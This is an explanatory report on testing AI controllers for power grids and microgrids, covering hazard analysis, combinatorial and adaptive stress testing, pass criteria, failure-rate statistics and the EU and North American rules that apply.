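| Too early or too late | The AI starts the diesel after the one-minute cloud has arrived |
| Too long or too short | The AI stops the diesel before the battery has recharged |

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) lists five parts of a full description: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. For the missing command, the full description is "the AI does not send a start command to the diesel while the battery's true charge is below 20%, so customers may lose power".

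The next step is to work out how this could happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) separates cases where the controller issues an unsafe command from cases where the equipment fails to receive a command or carry it out properly. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) illustrates an unsafe command with a spacecraft lander. The legs vibrate as they unfold, a sensor reports touchdown, and the computer turns off the thrusters while the lander is still in the air. The frozen charge reading could lead to an unsafe command in the same way, since the AI's rule may be reasonable for the charge it has been given.

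*A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) describes context tables, which list combinations of the variables a controller relies on. For degraded data, the table must include each variable's true value as well as its reported value.

| True charge | Reported charge | If the AI keeps the diesel off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Safe in steady sun |
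| High | Low | Safe for now, but the AI is ignoring its own data |
| Low | Low | Unsafe, and the AI's decision rule is at fault |
| Low | High | Unsafe, and bad data are at fault |

In a test based on the last row, the battery starts at 50% and supplies 1.2 MW with the diesel off, and testers freeze the charge reading. The true charge reaches the 10% reserve after an hour. The microgrid passes if the diesel is supplying power before then, whether the AI, the fallback or the operator started it. A companion test has the same pass mark, but testers leave the reading correct and cut the link just as the AI sends its start command.

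STPA does not show how likely any of these cases is, and two teams using it may list different cases. It is best at finding cases worth testing, and a more mechanical method can then vary the conditions around them.

### Covering 1,080 combinations with 30 tests

The matrix below has five factors. Ordinary measurement noise is present in every run, so it is not listed as a fault.

| Factor | Values | Number |
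| --- | --- | --- |
| Data fault | Gap, delay, frozen value, drift, wrong switch position, conflicting reports | 6 |
| Operating state | Steady sun, one-minute cloud, night, battery near its reserve, battery nearly full | 5 |
| AI's authority | Wide limits, narrow limits, approval, advice only | 4 |
| Operator's override | Before the data alarm, while the diesel is starting, after the diesel carries load | 3 |
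| Recovery | The reading recovers, the AI program restarts, the microgrid restarts from a blackout | 3 |

There are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,080 combinations. At an hour each, they would occupy a real-time bench for 45 days without a break.

Pairwise testing requires only that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. A list of tests that meets this requirement is called a covering array. The six faults and five operating states form 30 pairs, and each test can include only one of these pairs, so the list needs at least 30 tests.

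Thirty tests are also enough here. If five of the faults are numbered f = 0 to 4 and the operating states s = 0 to 4, pairing each of these faults with each state gives 25 tests. In each test, the remainder when f + s is divided by 5 determines the authority level, the remainder for f + 2s determines the override timing, and the remainder for f + 3s determines the recovery path. If a remainder has no matching value, any value of that factor can be used. These tests contain every pair of values except those involving the sixth fault, which five more tests cover. Engineers normally generate the tests with software such as ACTS or PICT, two of the tools named in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026).

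Such a short list can be justified because most software failures need only one or two conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports this pattern from studies between 1999 and 2004, in which progressively fewer failures needed three or more conditions and almost none needed more than six. In a NASA database program, single values triggered 67% of failures, and pairs brought the total to 93%. But NIST warns that testing all pairs is not enough.

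The microgrid's matrix contains 699 combinations of three values. Each test covers ten of them, so 30 tests can cover at most 300. Suppose the AI wrongly regains control only when the reading is frozen, the battery is near its reserve and the AI program restarts. Only one of the 30 tests combines the frozen reading with the low battery, and it uses one of the three recovery paths. If that path isn't the restart, the tests miss the failure. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 tests.

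Pairwise testing may also be weaker for AI than for ordinary software. Wan and Wang (*M3-Test*, 2026) tried every combination in a large set of altered images and misspelled questions on four small AI models that answer questions about pictures. For the two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that passed with each alteration alone failed under some combination. Pairwise lists of 25 tests found only 53–57% of those questions. Starting with the most severe alterations found 65–68%, and ordering tests by where other models had failed found about 80%.

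Picture questions differ greatly from power control, so the percentages won't apply to it. The ranking still suggests that a test team with records of earlier controllers should start with the combinations those controllers failed. In the same study, 11–14% of the questions that passed all 25 of the most severe combinations failed a milder one, so testing only the most severe combinations would have missed some failures.

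A covering array can include only the values that someone put in the matrix. For example, "frozen value" could mean frozen at 50% or at 31%, and a one-minute cloud could arrive 10 seconds before the diesel is ready or 10 seconds after.

### Searching for the most likely failure

A search can vary such details freely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a program that learns by trial and error which disturbances make a simulated system fail. It gives each run the score

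G = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R if the run ends in failure

G = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d if it does not

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, sₜ is the simulation state, and p is how likely that disturbance is in that state. R is a fixed reward for causing a failure, and d is the miss distance, which measures how far the run stayed from failing. The miss distance guides the program towards failures, and once it has found one, the probabilities guide it towards more likely ones.

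For the microgrid, d could be the smallest amount of energy left in the battery. Suppose the charge reading freezes in one run in 1,000, and a cloud follows in one of every ten such runs. That sequence has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and adds −9.2 to the score. A solar inverter trip (1 in 10,000) together with a diesel generator that fails to start (1 in 100) adds −13.8. If both sequences cause a blackout, the search would report the frozen reading and the cloud because they are more likely.

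Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of collisions, and looked for likely near misses between simulated aircraft. Their program chose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers and received the probability, the miss distance and whether a failure had occurred. It did not need access to the software's internal workings, so a test team can use the method on a supplier's AI without access to its code.

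The program returns to a promising point by replaying the same seeds, which works only if the simulation responds identically each time. A bench with a human operator will not respond identically, so the practical solution is to search in simulation and then repeat the worst cases with real controllers and operators.

A differential search runs two systems through the same disturbances and looks for cases in which only one fails. Comparing the AI with the baseline controller would find the failures that the AI adds. But if both controllers rely on the same frozen charge reading, both fail and the differential search misses the case, so testers need the ordinary search as well.

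Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. They trained a program to steer simulated vessels into the path of a ship with collision-avoidance software, and they report that the program can be adapted to work against another version of that software. For a power system, adapting such a program after each update of the AI could take less work than training a new one.

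Sitorus and colleagues also distinguish between finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures occur. Adaptive stress testing does not estimate frequency. Getting 40 blackouts in 1,000 runs does not mean the blackout rate is 4%, because the program steers the runs toward blackouts. A search that finds no failures does not prove the system is safe. The results also depend on the assumed probabilities, so if engineers set the probability of frozen readings far too low, the search may settle on a less important failure.

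### Pass criteria for the whole system

Testers should set the pass criteria before the first run, whichever method they use to choose the cases. The table gives possible criteria for the test in which the charge reading freezes at 50%.

| Criterion | What to measure | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits violated | Depth and duration of every violation, from the simulator's true values | Battery within 1.5 MW and above 10% charge; frequency within the agreed band |
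| Energy not supplied | Missing power multiplied by time, up to the planned end of the test | Zero |
| Time to a safe state | From the start of the fault until the diesel supplies at least 0.5 MW, with the battery above its reserve | 6 minutes |
| Wrong or missed fallbacks | Fallbacks without a fault, and faults without a fallback | None missed; at most one false fallback in a month of recorded normal data |
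| Failed overrides | Operator commands that do not reach the diesel or that another controller reverses | None |
| Repeated switching | Diesel starts and changes of control | No more than two of either in an hour |

The 0.5 MW mark is the diesel output needed to survive a complete loss of solar power. The six minutes allow 4.5 minutes for the energy count to raise the alarm and 35 seconds for the diesel to take load, leaving a margin of 55 seconds. Other tests need different marks. For example, if the solar inverter trips while the diesel is off, some customers will unavoidably lose power, so a fair limit might be the loss of two feeders for five minutes, or 0.6 MW × 5/60 hours = 0.05 MWh of undelivered energy.

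A run should have to meet every criterion, because an average can mask a severe failure. If 99 runs supply every customer and one leaves the whole 2.0 MW load without power for two hours, the average loss is only 0.04 MWh per run. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that average performance is a weak guide where rare events cause most of the damage. FLARE's restoration models are an example, with perfect medians but very bad worst cases.

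Task success is also different from safety, and *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots with injected faults, records the two separately. On the microgrid, a run that keeps power on for every customer but lets the battery fall to 3% is successful but unsafe, while a run that leaves the diesel generator on all night for no reason is safe but performs poorly. *EAST* also separately reports runs in which the planned challenge never took effect. For example, if testers freeze the charge reading while the battery is idle, the reading stays correct, so the run should not count as evidence that the system can handle a frozen reading.

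Testers should make sure that a run on the test bench can fail each criterion. In Shamseldein's 140-node simulation, which enforced power balance, the AI and the conventional controller had the same average lowest frequency, 59.407 Hz, so frequency could not be used to tell which was better.

When a run fails, Zheng and colleagues recommend recording the conditions and history that led to the failure rather than only counting it. They also advise testing close to safety limits and while the system is changing between normal and degraded operation. For the microgrid, that means adding runs in which the operator presses override just as the fallback is starting the diesel generator.

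### What 300 clean runs support

Suppose the true probability of failure in one run is p. If runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is about 1%. If the system failed in 1% of runs, the chance of 300 such runs in a row would be 4.9%.

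Small test sets provide only weak evidence of reliability, even when the controller passes every test. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports that its AI controller lasted to the end of all 20 simulated tests in which a line failed. Even if those tests were independent and representative, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the controller's failure rate under those conditions would be 14%.

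The meaning of a failure rate also depends on what each run represents. If each run represents one frozen reading and the site has two a year, a 1% failure rate means one failure every 50 years on average. If each run represents an ordinary hour of operation, the same rate means about 88 failures a year. Supporting a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, which at an hour each is more than three years on a real-time bench.

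One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 475 runs with no more than one failure to bring it back to 1%. Once the team fixes the fault, the other 299 results come from an earlier version of the system, so the count should start again unless engineers can show that the fix could not have affected those runs.

Retraining an AI can change it more than an ordinary software fix would. In Shamseldein's main results, the safety checks rejected 0.78% of the AI's proposals. They rejected 14% of the proposals from a second copy, which he trained separately on the full data. Clean runs are therefore evidence only about the copy tested, even when other copies are produced by the same method.

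The 3/n rule also requires runs that represent real use. The 30 pairwise tests do not represent it, because they give a blackout restart as much weight as a reading that recovers by itself. If all 30 pass, the team has covered every pair in the matrix, but it cannot claim a failure rate below 10%. To make that claim, it would have to draw faults, weather and operating states at random, roughly in proportion to how often they occur on the site.

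Simulator runs can look independent when they are not. A deterministic simulation that repeats one random seed 300 times has produced one result. More often the runs overlap partly, for example when testers use 30 days of weather and run each day ten times with small changes. A rough correction is

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs that share a day and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With n = 300, m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If ρ is 1, there are really only 30 runs.

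Failures often cluster. In Wan and Wang's study, questions with two or more failures were about five times as common as they would have been if failures had occurred at random. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary allowed for clustering when they calculated the uncertainty of FLARE's results. They kept the five versions of each grid fault together, so the versions did not count as five separate faults.

Operators cause a similar problem because they learn. An operator who has once caught a frozen charge reading will check it first in every later session. If six operators each complete 50 runs without a mistake, only six of the 300 runs, each operator's first encounter with the frozen reading, resemble a surprise on a real shift. Six clean first encounters give a 95% upper confidence bound of 39% on the error rate. Testers can mix several faults in an unpredictable order and recruit operators from other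 sites, but they should still report first encounters separately. They will rarely be able to find 300 operators who have never seen the fault, so claims about human performance will usually have much weaker statistical support than claims about software.

### Runs that do not finish

All these calculations assume that every run produced a result. A July 2026 study by Shamseldein shows how much can depend on runs that produced none. The study tested a Decision Transformer, a program that learns from past operating records to predict which action goes with a chosen target score. To test it against equipment failures, Shamseldein simulated the loss of each of the 20 most heavily loaded lines and each of the 20 largest generators.

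| Test | Attempted | Converged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of a line | 20 | 1 |
| Loss of a generator | 20 | 20 |

In the other 19 line cases, the program that calculates voltages and power flows found no solution. Shamseldein reports that the AI and the conventional controller kept frequency at 60 Hz "in every converged case". That is true of all 21 converged cases, but only one involved a line. One run without a failure puts an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate, so the study provides almost no evidence about how the AI handles line failures.

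Shamseldein attributes the problem to the solver rather than the controller. The 140-node model has tightly connected regions and little margin before its voltages collapse, so the standard solution method, Newton–Raphson, has difficulty with changes in the network. He suggests other solvers that could cover more of the cases.

The explanation is plausible, since Newton–Raphson can fail even when a stable solution exists, but it can also fail because there is none. Shamseldein writes that the 19 cases ran into "voltage-collapse trajectories", and lists voltage collapse among the dangers that the AI's safety checks do not cover. In July 2026, RC West's coordinators treated a similar failure to converge as a possible emergency. Shamseldein does not report a test that would distinguish the two explanations, such as solving the 19 cases by another method.

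Leaving out unfinished runs is dangerous because the hardest cases are often the ones that crash a simulator. A team should record every run it starts and calculate the upper bound on the failure rate twice, once excluding unfinished runs and once counting them as failures. If 290 of 300 runs pass and ten stop early, the two bounds are about 1% and about 5.6%. The team should publish both figures until it knows why the ten stopped.

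Testers can often find out why a run didn't finish by repeating it with a different solver, first under the AI and then under the baseline controller. If both repeats finish, the original solver was probably at fault, and testers can score the run as a pass or a failure like any other. If the grid collapses only under the AI, the AI has failed the test. If it collapses under both, the line failure may be more than any controller could handle, and the remedy may be to run the grid with more margin beforehand.

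## What laws, standards and guidance require

A team that chose its test cases and pass marks this carefully would go further than the main AI and grid rules in Europe and North America require. The EU's AI Act and NERC's reliability standards for North America's large grids are binding. IEEE and ISO/IEC standards are voluntary unless a regulator adopts them or a contract requires them. Cybersecurity agencies, NERC and the British regulator Ofgem have also published non-binding advice.

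| Document | Force | Testing | Whole system? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Law, with the relevant duties starting in December 2027 | Tests of high-risk AI before use | Not explicitly |
| NERC standard on remedial action schemes | Binding | A functional test every 6 or 12 years | The whole scheme, in segments if the owner prefers |
| NERC standard on lost control centres | Binding | A yearly switch to the backup | The control centre and its staff, without bad data |
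| NERC standard on real-time data quality | Binding | None; it requires procedures and an alarm monitor | No |
| NERC standard on restoration | Binding | Simulations or tests of the plan, and black-start tests | No |
| IEEE 2800.2 | Voluntary until adopted | Checks of a plant from design to operation | The plant, without AI or operators |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information only | None | No |
| Cybersecurity agencies' guidance | Advice | Staged tests, ending on the live system | Suggested in part |
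| NERC's white paper and Ofgem's guidance | Advice | No set test | No |

### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components used in supplying electricity. To qualify under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the AI must directly protect the infrastructure against events that would injure people or damage property. A member state must also have identified the company using it as a critical entity under a separate directive. The same AI falls outside this category at a company without that status, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes. An owner of the example microgrid would probably not have that status.

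The draft's electricity examples show how narrow the category is.

| What the AI does | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guards a site's perimeter with cameras, radar or drones | Yes | It directly protects the infrastructure |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Detects anomalies for an operator to check | No | It only adds to the operator's information |
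| Warns of a coming outage | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Forecasts demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts grid imbalances | No | It has no direct link to harm, although its errors could affect stability |

The two kinds of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart because an operator who checks an anomaly is often deciding about load or stability. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that, under the draft, human involvement does not affect how an AI is classified. But the Commission excludes some of these tools partly because an operator reviews their output.

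None of the electricity examples sends a command to equipment. The closest comparison is from road traffic, where the draft treats an AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk but excludes one that only analyses traffic flow. By that reasoning, an AI that sends set-points to keep lines from overloading should count as high-risk. The microgrid's AI is harder to classify because its purpose is to save fuel, and the draft excludes AI that only improves cost or efficiency. At a critical entity, an AI guard that blocked the scheduler's dangerous commands would probably be high-risk, so the law could require more evidence about the guard than about the AI it checks.

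Under the draft, companies should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A baseline controller does not justify taking the AI out of the high-risk category if it relies on the same frozen charge reading as the AI. Because leaving that category would also remove the duty to test whether the handover works, a backup should affect the classification only after tests have shown that it works when the AI's data are bad.

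In explaining why a traffic analysis tool is not high-risk, the Commission distinguishes loss of service from physical harm. This distinction is also awkward for electricity, because much of the harm in a blackout comes from the loss of service, for instance when a patient's breathing equipment at home has no power.

The EU amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026, after the draft appeared. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that an AI system can qualify either because its purpose is safety or because its failure would endanger health, safety or property, whatever its purpose. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) focuses on purpose, which the provider determines, and states that a system meant solely for performance optimisation or automation has no safety function. A scheduler designed to save fuel would therefore probably not count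 as a safety component, even though a single reading that stopped updating could lead it to cut power to every customer.

The final guidelines will have to follow the new definition. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 June 2026, and in September the European Commission's help-desk page *Critical Infrastructure* still referred readers to the draft. The Commission says its examples can be updated, so it could easily add an AI that sends set-points.

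### Articles 9, 14 and 15

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the vendor, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. Before the system goes on the market or into service, the provider must test it against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

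These articles cover much of what an integrated test examines. For example, a stop button that halted only the microgrid's AI would not reliably leave the system in a safe state. Article 15's reference to other systems is also a good argument for testing the AI together with the baseline controller.

The testing duty in Article 9 of the EU AI Act falls on the provider and concerns the AI system. A vendor that sells one program to fifty sites could test it thoroughly on a simulator and still miss a problem at one site, such as a gateway that puts new time stamps on old readings. The company using the AI has its own duties, such as following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and monitoring how it works. The Act does not expressly require that company to test the AI together with its own equipment and operators during a fault.

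Technical standards are supposed to fill in the Act's details, and a provider that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management at organisations that provide AI. The others were still in development, so providers had no official European method for testing resilience to bad data.

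This delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties. For AI in critical infrastructure, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, as McCann FitzGerald explains, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A power company could therefore install an AI in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting Articles 9, 14 and 15. The exemption also discourages improvements. For example, the company might decide that redesigning the AI to detect a frozen reading was not worth the new obligations.

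### North American reliability standards

Among NERC's standards, PRC-012, which covers remedial action schemes, comes closest to requiring an integrated test. These schemes detect a predetermined condition, such as the loss of two lines, and automatically disconnect generators or customers or reconfigure the grid. Before a new or functionally modified scheme goes into service, its owner must submit the design to the reliability coordinator and resolve any reliability problems the coordinator finds. The owner must then test the scheme's function, either end to end or in segments, at least every six years, or every twelve if its impact is limited.

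Segment testing is practical because a full test might mean disconnecting a power station. However, segment testing can miss faults that depend on timing across the whole path, such as a delayed "stop" command that reaches a diesel generator after the operator has started it.

A supervised AI would probably not count as a remedial action scheme, because it responds to changing conditions rather than a predetermined one. The definition also excludes automatic generation control, the conventional software that adjusts power plants every few seconds, and an AI doing the same job would probably be excluded too.

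TOP-010, the standard on real-time data, addresses two of the failures in the August 2003 blackout. Transmission operators must have a procedure for judging the quality of their data, showing it to control-room staff and dealing with problems. They must also have a monitor that warns staff when the alarm program fails, which FirstEnergy lacked. The standard does not require operators to freeze a reading deliberately and check whether staff notice.

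EOP-008, on the loss of a control centre, requires a yearly test in which staff simulate the loss, switch to their backup and run it for at least two hours. The primary and backup must not depend on each other. The same rule would suit an AI and its baseline controller, because it would prohibit them from sharing a gateway. A utility could also test the AI with a frozen reading during the yearly exercise, with little extra work.

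EOP-005 requires operators to verify their restoration plans at least every five years, using real events, simulations or tests, and to test each black-start plant at least every three years. A utility could meet both requirements without checking how control is returned to an AI.

These standards apply to the bulk power system, which broadly means transmission lines at 100 kV and above and the larger plants connected to them. The standards would not cover the example microgrid. Its owner might not have to submit test results for the AI to NERC or any EU authority, so any testing requirement would have to come from a local regulator, an insurer or the contract with the vendor.

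NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations treats AI as an aid to system operators. It is advisory and does not require any testing. NERC's work on plant testing has since become more detailed, but it concerns inverters. Texas RE (2026), the body that monitors compliance in most of Texas, outlined a draft NERC guideline on commissioning solar, wind and battery plants. The draft covers site-specific test plans, inspection of the plant as built, periodic tests, and failure modes in plants with complex controls. NERC also sought comments in August 2026 on a paper about validating equipment models. Guidelines and white papers are not enforceable, although the subjects covered here match many of the problems at Hornsea and in Spain.

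### What the voluntary standards add

IEEE 2800.2 is a recommended practice for checking whether a solar, wind or battery plant meets IEEE 2800, the performance standard for connecting such plants to transmission grids. Engineers first run type tests on individual inverters and evaluate the plant's design. They then inspect the finished plant, run commissioning tests, compare its behaviour with its model and continue to monitor it.

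The plant-level checks matter because an inverter's certificate does not cover the cables, transformers and plant controller around the inverter. A plant-level evaluation might catch problems like the one at Hornsea, where onshore and offshore controls interacted badly within one site. IEEE 2800.2 does not cover testing an AI that dispatches the plant or the operator who supervises it. IEEE 2030.8 is more relevant to the AI because it covers testing a microgrid's controller, but data faults and operator overrides would need to be added to its tests too.

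ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals with AI in functional safety, the engineering discipline of making sure that automatic protection works when needed. It classifies AI partly by whether it makes decisions within a safety function, affects that function from outside, or is separated from it well enough to have no effect. The microgrid's scheduler probably belongs in the second group, since it does not operate the protective relays but can make them act more often. This description is more useful than the AI Act's division between safety components and everything else. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, but a follow-on series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to supply them.

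### The guidance from CISA and its partners

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) contains the most specific advice on AI in control systems. Nine agencies from seven countries published it that December. Operational technology means the computers, including SCADA systems, that control physical equipment. The guidance is explicitly voluntary.

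The paper recommends testing an AI first on infrastructure built for testing, where simple simulations can be repeated quickly. Operators can then move to more realistic systems, including hardware-in-the-loop, and should put the AI into live use only after sufficient testing elsewhere. Virtual controllers can save time when physical effects don't matter, but those effects matter for the example microgrid because the 30 seconds the diesel generator takes to start determines whether customers keep their power.

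The agencies also advise companies to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a standard of performance or safety. A threshold based on outputs would miss the frozen charge reading, because the AI's commands would still look sensible. At least one threshold should therefore depend on the input data, as the microgrid's energy count does.

CISA also advises operators to add the new failure states that AI introduces to their safety and incident procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. On the microgrid, these states would include an AI that has stopped while its last command is still in force, and a locked-out AI that keeps sending commands. The procedure for each state should describe what the operator will see on the screen, so that the test team can check the display against it.

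The agencies are more cautious about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in control systems. They recommend limiting active control by any AI without a person involved, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Models have improved a great deal since December 2025, but better reasoning would not help an AI that receives a false reading and has no other data to check it against.

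CISA's advice on contracts may be the easiest to apply. Buyers should be able to disable AI features themselves, and vendors should notify buyers on finding that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, separate from human users and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator might be unable to tell whether the operator or the AI had stopped a diesel generator.

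The guidance gives no pass marks, and its advice on testing does not call for a trial in which an operator takes over while the data is bad. The agencies observe that most international AI standards suit office computing better than control systems.

Ofgem's 2025 guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector covers governance, risk and staff competence as well as safety, but adds no new obligations. New York's audit of utilities' use of AI could influence how companies keep records and assign responsibility, but it examines practices and does not test what happens when a meter's reading freezes.

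### Who has to accept the evidence

For AI in critical infrastructure, the AI Act lets the provider assess its own compliance without an outside body. Authorities can later examine the classification, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. These checks may come only after an accident. Britain's experience with self-certification at Hornsea is a good reason to involve an outside reviewer earlier.

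PRC-012 is a better model because the reliability coordinator must be satisfied with the scheme before it enters service. The coordinator did not build the scheme and is responsible for the grid that a failure would harm. AEMO's hold points work similarly for new Australian plants.

For the example microgrid, it would be sensible to divide the decision according to what each person knows. The vendor would certify which version of the AI the team tested. The site's control engineer would accept the results on data checks and fallback. The senior operator would accept the results on override, and could refuse if the screen was confusing. Someone independent of the vendor and the project budget, perhaps an engineer from the insurer, would then approve live operation. The owner would still be responsible if the evidence was wrong.

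### When to test again

Legal requirements for new tests mostly apply when the product changes. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A vendor could therefore describe monthly retraining in the first assessment and then retrain without a new one. This is risky because separately trained copies of an AI can behave very differently, as Shamseldein's did.

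PRC-012 is stricter about logic. Its definition of a functional modification includes any change to a scheme's logic other than correcting existing errors, as well as changes to the conditions the scheme monitors, the actions it takes, and its level of redundancy. If applied to AI, this definition would cover nearly every retraining.

Neither rule calls for retesting when the night shift gets smaller, although this can undermine a safety case just as new software can. The table lists suggested triggers for retesting the microgrid.

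| Change | Example | Minimum retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The vendor retrains or replaces the AI | All integrated cases in simulation, then the worst ones on the bench with an operator |
| Data | A technician installs a new battery gateway | Freeze, delay and cut each reading that passes through it, for the AI and the baseline controller |
| Network | The owner replaces the diesel or connects more customers | Recalculate the switching limits, then repeat the cloud and fallback tests |
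| Staffing | An on-call engineer replaces the night operator | A timed, unannounced takeover using the new rota |

A network change that looks harmless can lower a safe operating limit. If a replacement diesel needs 45 seconds to start instead of 30, the one-minute cloud removes another 0.2 MW of solar output before the engine is ready. The AI may then leave the diesel off only while the battery supplies less than about 0.83 MW, down from 1.03 MW. Someone who checked only that the new engine started properly would leave the old limit in place.

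Small changes can add up. Five modest increases in load might each seem too minor for a retest, so the site should compare its current configuration with the one it last tested, not with last month's. Repeating a few test cases each year would catch changes that nobody recorded.

### Whether integrated tests should be compulsory

The strongest reason to make these tests mandatory is that the power company pays for them, while customers bear most of the cost of a blackout. A company can save money by skipping the tests, usually without consequences, because dangerous combinations of degraded data and operator override are rare. In 2025, Red Eléctrica assumed in its planning that every generator met its obligations, but some did not. Grid operators would run a similar risk if they had to assume that each company had tested its AI properly.

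Cost is a serious objection for small sites. At an hour each, the 120 tests needed to cover every combination of three conditions would take 120 hours. Repeating them after each monthly update would take 1,440 hours a year, or 60 days of continuous running, which could cost a 2 MW microgrid more than the AI saves in fuel. Owners might then refuse updates, including ones that fix faults.

A lighter rule would avoid most of this. The vendor would run the long list of tests once for each version, and each site would test only what is specific to that site. Testing each of the six data faults once, with the operator taking over every time, would fit into a working day. Regulators could reserve the full programme for AI that acts without approval on equipment whose failure would affect many thousands of people.

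Confidentiality is harder to resolve. An attacker could learn from a good test report which reading to freeze and how long the operators will take to notice. CISA warns that network diagrams and safety-related information have lasting value to adversaries. The European draft lets critical entities withhold their status from suppliers by writing the Act's requirements into a contract without explaining why. This protects the company, but the vendor may end up testing for a site it knows little about.

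Too much secrecy would prevent anyone outside the company from judging the evidence. ENTSO-E's experts had trouble getting data even after the Iberian blackout. Regulators could require companies to show the full results to an independent assessor and publish only a summary. The summary would give the number of runs and failures, which parts were simulated and whether real operators took part, none of which would help an attacker much.

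Critics of detailed rules can also point to the AI Act, whose duties the EU postponed before they started to apply, partly because the standards were not ready. A requirement written around today's neural networks could become obsolete even sooner. Data faults change much more slowly than AI technology does. An alarm program stalled in 2003 and a reading froze in 2019, and either fault could affect any AI that a control room might buy. A law could require tests with missing, frozen and conflicting data and a human takeover, and leave the pass marks to a standard that engineers revise every few years. The assessor should add one or two faults that the company does not know about in advance, because vendors would be tempted to design for a fixed list.
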